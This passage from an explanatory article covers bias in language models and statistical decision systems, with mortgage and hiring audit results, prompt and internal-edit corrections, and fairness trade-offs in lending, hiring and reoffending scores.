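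Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap. It refused 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 34.0 per cent when the same applications came from White neighbourhoods. The table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points, across five states and three minority groups. The last two columns show the effect of adding an instruction.

| Model | No added instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as a fair-lending examiner |
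|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

Neither instruction helped every model. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but also made it cite credit history more often when it refused applications from minority neighbourhoods, even though the applications contained no credit history. Llama Open Finance, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for finance, had a smaller gap than the general model but was more likely to cite a lack of cash for applications from minority neighbourhoods.

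In its decisions, Mistral treated the original applications and their White-neighbourhood versions almost equally. But when it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave the reason "other" for 51.3 per cent of the originals and 7.7 per cent of the White-neighbourhood versions. Applicants given that reason don't know what to correct or dispute.

These gaps may be larger than they would be at a bank. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little information besides the neighbourhood. All four models were also small, and the prompts did not use the chat format they were trained on, which could have weakened the effect of the added instructions.

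### Why the results point in different directions

Gao and colleagues suggest that preference training pushed models from favouring White applicants to favouring Black ones, and that later models moved back towards neutrality. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested fit this account, because they derive from a model trained only to predict the next word. But Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023 and did not compare versions of the same model with and without preference training, so they cannot rule out changes in pretraining data or other parts of the process as the cause.

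A related idea is that preference training corrects judgements about openly named groups but leaves indirect associations alone. The dialect experiments support this, but the task must matter too. Llama 3.1 8B favours Black names in hiring but refuses more mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, even though the mortgage prompt openly stated the percentage of minority residents. In hiring, college names also helped Black applicants, although they were only indirect clues to race. A model may have learned from human feedback how to treat a Black job applicant without learning anything about neighbourhoods.

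Whether a model appears to favor women or men can depend on what is measured, even for the same résumé. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women, in some cases three times as likely, and rated them as more qualified. But the models also recommended lower pay for women, in some models about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man.

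Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap using 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Five models estimated salaries 1 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions, but those versions also used words such as "decisive", while the female ones used words such as "empathetic". In a test with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording and the applicant's stated gender separately. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models when the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when the prompt described the model as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from wording, which may also differ between real men's and women's résumés.

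The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a job. Black personas gave the lowest ratings when the advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, and inclusive wording largely removed the difference. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models scored both men and women lower than the nameless copies, while others scored both higher, a pattern that a test comparing only men with women could miss.

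### Correcting the data, the prompt or the model

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, but the hiring and mortgage tests show that instructions against bias are unreliable. Solved examples in the prompt can help more. Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, weighted toward the occupations where it was most biased, and its average gap fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points. Another method, replacing loaded terms with neutral ones and then asking the question again, cut the gap to 5.7 points. But in Mistral and Falcon, the original pattern of bias remained strong after the same treatment.

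Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a résumé, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, much like a word vector. They averaged these lists over texts about Black people and texts about White people, and used the difference to define a line from one group to the other. They did the same for men and women. Whenever the model processes an applicant, the edit moves its internal list to the midpoint of each line:

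edited list = original list − (position on the line − midpoint) × direction of the line

Suppose texts about White people average 4 on the race line and texts about Black people average 2. The edit places every applicant at 3 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

This reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, under the same realistic prompts where written instructions had failed. It also worked when only a college indicated race, even though the researchers had found the line using a separate set of artificial texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method resembles the correction to word vectors that left gendered words clustered together, so some information about race and sex probably remains, although Karvonen and Marks found clearly smaller gaps in the decisions themselves.

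The internal edit was the most successful of these fixes in hiring tests, but none of these studies compared it with corrected training data on the same task. The best evidence about training data comes from the older RoBERTa experiments, where simple rebalancing failed. Developers of newer chatbots have rarely published enough about their training data for outsiders to trace a hiring or lending decision back to it. An employer that uses a commercial chatbot cannot make the internal edit, because it has no access to the model's weights.

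## Whether a model can be free of the bias in its data

None of the corrections described so far removed every trace of bias. Whether a better one could do so depends on what "free of bias" means, and people use the phrase in at least four senses:

- The model makes no assumptions beyond its data.
- Its decisions do not depend on a protected attribute.
- It makes mistakes at the same rate for every group.
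- Its decisions are the ones it would make if prejudice or faulty recording had never distorted the data.

No model can predict outcomes for kinds of cases missing from its data without preferring some rules to others. Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes eight possible kinds of applicant. It has seen six of them, and each kind either always repaid or always defaulted. Four rules fit these records perfectly, because each of the two unseen kinds might repay or default. For either unseen kind, two of the rules predict repayment and two predict default, so the lender needs some other basis for choosing, such as a preference for the simplest rule.

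Every program that learns has such a preference, but critics of automated decisions usually object to unfair discrimination, which *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) calls "bias of moral import", rather than to the preference itself. A technical preference can still lead to discrimination. For example, a program trained to maximize average accuracy tends to prefer rules that suit the majority.

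Removing all dependence on a protected attribute is easy if decisions can be random, but much harder if the model has to be useful. If the recorded default rates of two groups differ, a model that predicts those records well must give the groups different average scores. Whether this difference is a fault depends on whether the records are accurate.

### One set of records, several histories

Suppose a lender has these records of past borrowers:

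| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as defaulted | 100 | 190 |
| Recorded as repaid | 900 | 810 |

At least four different histories could have produced them:

| What happened | True default rate, group A | True default rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| The records are complete and correct | 10% | 19% |
| Staff recorded 90 of group B's 900 repaid loans as defaults | 10% | 10% |
| Group B had 1,900 borrowers, and the lender lost the records of 900 who repaid | 10% | 10% |
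| Staff recorded 50 of group B's 860 repaid loans as defaults | 10% | 14% |

A model that gives group B a 19 per cent risk is right if the records are correct, but its estimate is nearly double the true risk if staff mislabelled 90 loans or the lender lost 900 records. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data equally well, so nobody can choose between them by studying the data. A million records per group would still show rates of 10 and 19 per cent. More features would not necessarily help either, because the wrong labels could follow a pattern in those features too.

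*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes the same problem in predicting reoffending, because nobody can usually measure the true reoffending rates behind arrest records. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, which suggests that many offenders never enter the records.

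Evidence from outside the records can settle the question. The lender could check 100 of group B's recorded defaults against bank statements. If the records were correct, all 100 would be real defaults, but if staff had mislabelled 90 loans, only about 53 would be. All 100 would also be real if the lender had lost the records of people who repaid, so it would also need a separate count of the loans it had made. Outside evidence can come from audit studies in hiring and from random checks in welfare.

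### Assuming an answer

Without outside evidence, a developer has to make an assumption. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe the two usual ones. They distinguish the qualities on which a decision should depend (the "construct space") from the recorded measurements of those qualities (the "observed space"). For example, a college may want to admit people who persevere, but have only applicants' answers to a survey about perseverance.

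The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records measure the relevant qualities accurately. If so, a fair model treats people with similar records similarly, and forcing the groups' results to match would be unfair. In the lending example, the model should then give group B a risk of 19 per cent.

The other assumption is the "we're all equal" view mentioned earlier. If the groups have nearly the same underlying qualities, any large difference in their records must come from how someone measured them. The developer should then equalise the groups' results, because treating people with similar records similarly would only pass on the distortion. In the lending example, both groups should have an average risk of 10 per cent.

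The recorded default rates and the assumption that both groups default equally often can both be wrong. If group B's true default rate is 14 per cent, a model that reproduces the recorded rates overstates the group's risk by 5 percentage points, and one that equalises the groups' rates understates it by 4.

Friedler and colleagues interpret methods that alter the training data, including early work by Kamiran and Calders, as attempts to reconstruct people's true qualities by assuming that all groups are equal. Reweighting relies on the same assumption.

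Some people accept that groups currently differ but think a decision should ignore the difference, because its causes, such as poor local schools, were outside anyone's control. Their reason for correcting the data is moral, so evidence such as bank statements could not prove them wrong. This also makes it hard to say what an undistorted world would look like, since a college could correct for a badly written exam question, for unequal schools, or for everything that has happened to applicants since birth. *Five views on the foundations of data science* reports a related objection by the researcher Abeba Birhane, that talk of "fixing" bias assumes a single correct answer.

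*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that this disagreement is between the two assumptions, although people often describe it as one between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. The paper's reason is that individual and group measures can each express either assumption. For example, a college that thinks an exam understates group B's ability could use an individual measure that treats a score of 60 from group B as similar to a 65 from group A. A lender that trusts its records could use a group measure that allows the groups' default rates to differ.

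### Why some gap in errors remains

Even perfect records would not make a model fair by every measure. The best-known dispute about this concerns Compas, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. The company behind Compas replied, also correctly, that people with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

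Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. Their proof starts with calibration, which means that in each group, 30 per cent of the people who score 30 per cent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The scores in each group therefore add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome.

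In the table in the first section, 90 of group A's 1,000 applicants would default, as would 280 of group B's. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default. If these averages are the same in both groups, then

910x + 90y = 90

720x + 280y = 280

The first equation gives x = 0.099 × (1 − y) and the second gives x = 0.389 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, so the model must predict every loan perfectly. If defaulters score 0.5 on average, people who would repay must average about 0.05 in group A and 0.19 in group B. The scores in group B must add up to a larger total, and an imperfect model assigns part of that total to people who would repay.

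Chouldechova gives a version for yes-or-no decisions, which can be written as

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × true positive rate

In the Compas data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. The first term is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. If the other two terms are equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants has to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. A court could equalise the false positive rates and keep the false discovery rates equal, but the score would then miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that letting the false discovery rates differ may sometimes be better, since even a small difference allows a wide range of other error rates.

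Fairness remains possible despite these proofs. The conflict shrinks as base rates become more alike or predictions improve, and a developer who gives up calibration can equalise both the false positive and the true positive rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk scores, so the conflict applies to a panel of judges as well as to software.

The theorem also takes the labels as given, so it cannot show that a recorded difference in base rates is real. If police arrest Black people more often for the same offences, part of the conflict in the Compas data may come from the records. In the lending example, the conflict looks unavoidable from the records, but it would disappear if staff had mislabelled 90 loans and the groups' true default rates were equal.

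Choosing between the measures remains a moral question, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a choice. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. If that is right, failing to equalise them matters much less.

### Finding the best rule in biased records

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that a fairness requirement can sometimes lead a developer to the most accurate rule even when the training data are badly biased. In their model, group A's records are correct, but some of group B's records are missing and some of its good outcomes are labeled bad. They also assume that the most accurate rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, so the groups have the same base rate.

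Suppose an employer has records of 2,000 past workers from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, half of the workers passed a skills test, and 80 per cent of those who passed did well in the job, compared with 20 per cent of those who failed. The best rule is therefore to hire people who pass the test. But managers recorded half of group B's good workers as bad.

| Group B | Passed the test | Failed the test |
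|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 400 | 100 |
| Recorded as good | 200 | 50 |
| Recorded as bad | 300 | 450 |

Most people in group B who passed the test now have a bad label. By these labels, rejecting everyone in group B makes 250 mistakes and following the test makes 350, so an ordinary training program would reject them all.

Suppose the employer requires equal true positive rates, a condition known as equal opportunity. A model that rejects everyone in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it must also reject everyone in group A. Rejecting everyone results in 1,250 mistakes, compared with 750 for following the test in both groups. Following the test also meets the requirement, because 80 per cent of the workers recorded as good in each group had passed it. The managers' prejudice did not change that percentage, since they mislabelled the same share of good workers whether or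 not those workers had passed. The employer therefore finds the best rule without knowing how many labels are wrong.

The method works under two conditions. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best rule, and ν the share of group B's good outcomes that carry a bad label. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's good and bad outcomes that remain in the data. Then

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

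(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If the first condition fails, the program does best on the biased records by rejecting everyone in both groups, and if the second fails, it does best by accepting everyone. Both conditions hold when group A is large enough and the best rule is accurate enough. If group B is no more than a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the method works for any amount of mislabelling or missing data, as long as some correctly labelled good outcomes and some bad outcomes remain. In the example, the method would work until group B made up three-quarters of the workers.

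Reweighting would work in this example too. The employer would count each of group B's recorded good workers three times, so that the ratio of good to bad workers matched group A's. Among those who passed the test, good workers would then outweigh bad ones by 600 to 300. Reweighting also works if the only fault is that some of group B's good workers are missing from the data.

Reweighting can fail when some records are missing and others are mislabelled. In what is essentially Blum and Stangl's example, a quarter of a group of 800 people pass a perfectly accurate test, so 200 are good workers and 600 are bad. The employer loses the records of 400 bad workers and mislabels 100 good ones as bad, which leaves 100 people recorded as good and 300 as bad. The share recorded as good is still a quarter, the same as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. But the people who passed are now split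 evenly between good and bad labels, and a little more mislabelling would lead the model to reject everyone. Requiring the model to satisfy equal opportunity still produces the right rule.

The choice of fairness measure also matters. Suppose half of each group are good workers, but half of group B's good workers are missing from the records. A rule that selects exactly the good workers would then select half of group A's records but only a third of group B's, so requiring equal selection rates in the records would exclude that rule.

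Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the method fails for this model whenever either condition is not met. They extend the result to cases in which the best rule is more reliable for some people than for others, and to any data if the model can decline to decide uncertain cases. Both extensions still require the best rule to be fair on the true data. Recovery also becomes impossible under some kinds of bias that distort the data repeatedly. Sharma and Deshpande call the models of bias they study "simplistic".

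Like the tests by Wick and colleagues, the result shows that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. However, it avoids the identification problem by assuming that the groups have equal base rates, and it also assumes that labelling mistakes within group B are unrelated to the features. If the managers had mislabelled 200 good workers who passed the test and none who failed it, only 67 per cent of group B's recorded good workers would have passed, compared with 80 per cent in group A. The requirement would then rule out the test. The model also leaves out private information that affects whose outcomes are known. Such information can cause the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe.

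### Gaps that come from the algorithm

In June 2020 a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data, which consisted mainly of pictures of white people. He said that if the program had trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Stinson, who recounts the exchange, says the view that bias comes from the data is popular among AI researchers. But LeCun's example also supports the opposite view, that bias comes from the program's design, because both versions would make everyone look like the majority in their training data and a different design might not.

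Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that design choices can create or worsen bias. For example, a model's accuracy for underrepresented groups can be affected by how long it trains and by privacy techniques that limit what it learns about any one person. Hooker also doubts that developers can rely on correcting the data, because they would need to know in advance which attributes will cause harm and have complete labels for them. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that these conditions are rarely met.

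Accurate data and a reasonable-sounding goal can still produce a gap between groups. Suppose a health service wants to place two clinics along a road so that people travel the shortest total distance. A thousand people live at the start of the road, another thousand live 10 kilometres along it, and 20 live 25 kilometres along it. Putting a clinic in each of the two large settlements gives the shortest total, 300 kilometres, while moving one to the small settlement would raise the total to 10,000. The 20 people therefore travel 15 kilometres each and everyone else travels none, although the records are complete and correct. Stinson describes the same effect in k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, and reports that a small change to its goal can remove it.

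A similar dispute arose in 2020, when Britain cancelled school-leaving exams because of Covid and used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. If no student at a school had ever received the top grade, the algorithm could not award that grade to anyone there, however good the student was. Students at private schools gained on average, while those at state schools in poor areas lost. Stinson blames the way the model used each school's past results rather than the results themselves, since they were complete and arguably less biased than teachers' grades. One could reply that past results also reflect inequality between schools, in which case the bias came from both the data and the design.

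An algorithm can create a gap between groups without any training data. School boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for lessons. The surnames were accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

By contrast, Cowgill and colleagues ran an experiment with 400 engineers and traced most of the bias to the data. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) lists seven sources of harm, from data collection to the use of the finished system.

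The data and the model's design are often hard to separate as causes of bias, even in principle. In the clinic example, the health service could help the small settlement by changing its goal or by counting each of the 20 residents 34 times in the data, and either change would move a clinic. In practice, the choice depends on which change takes fewer resources, and Hooker's strongest point is that changing the design may take fewer than collecting more data.

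### Comparing the model with people

No model can be free of bias in every sense, so some people argue that a model only has to be less biased than the process it replaces. Chouldechova cites a large body of research finding that statistical predictions tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and warns against abandoning them because of "negative headlines".

However, accuracy and bias are different, and even a direct comparison of bias depends on the measure. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 6 per cent of creditworthy people in group A and 12 per cent in group B, while a model wrongly refuses 2 per cent and 5 per cent. The gap is smaller with the model, at 3 percentage points instead of 6, but creditworthy people in group B are 2.5 times as likely as those in group A to be refused, up from twice as likely. Most people would still prefer the model, because it makes fewer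 mistakes about both groups. If it wrongly refused 13 per cent of creditworthy people in group B, they would be worse off than with the loan officers, even though group A would be better off.

The comparison also requires trustworthy labels for the decisions of both the model and the existing process, and even Amsterdam lacked these when it compared Smart Check with its caseworkers. The existing process may also be a very low standard. A model that is fairer than careless loan officers could still be less fair than well-trained ones, or than a simple published rule that applicants can check for themselves.
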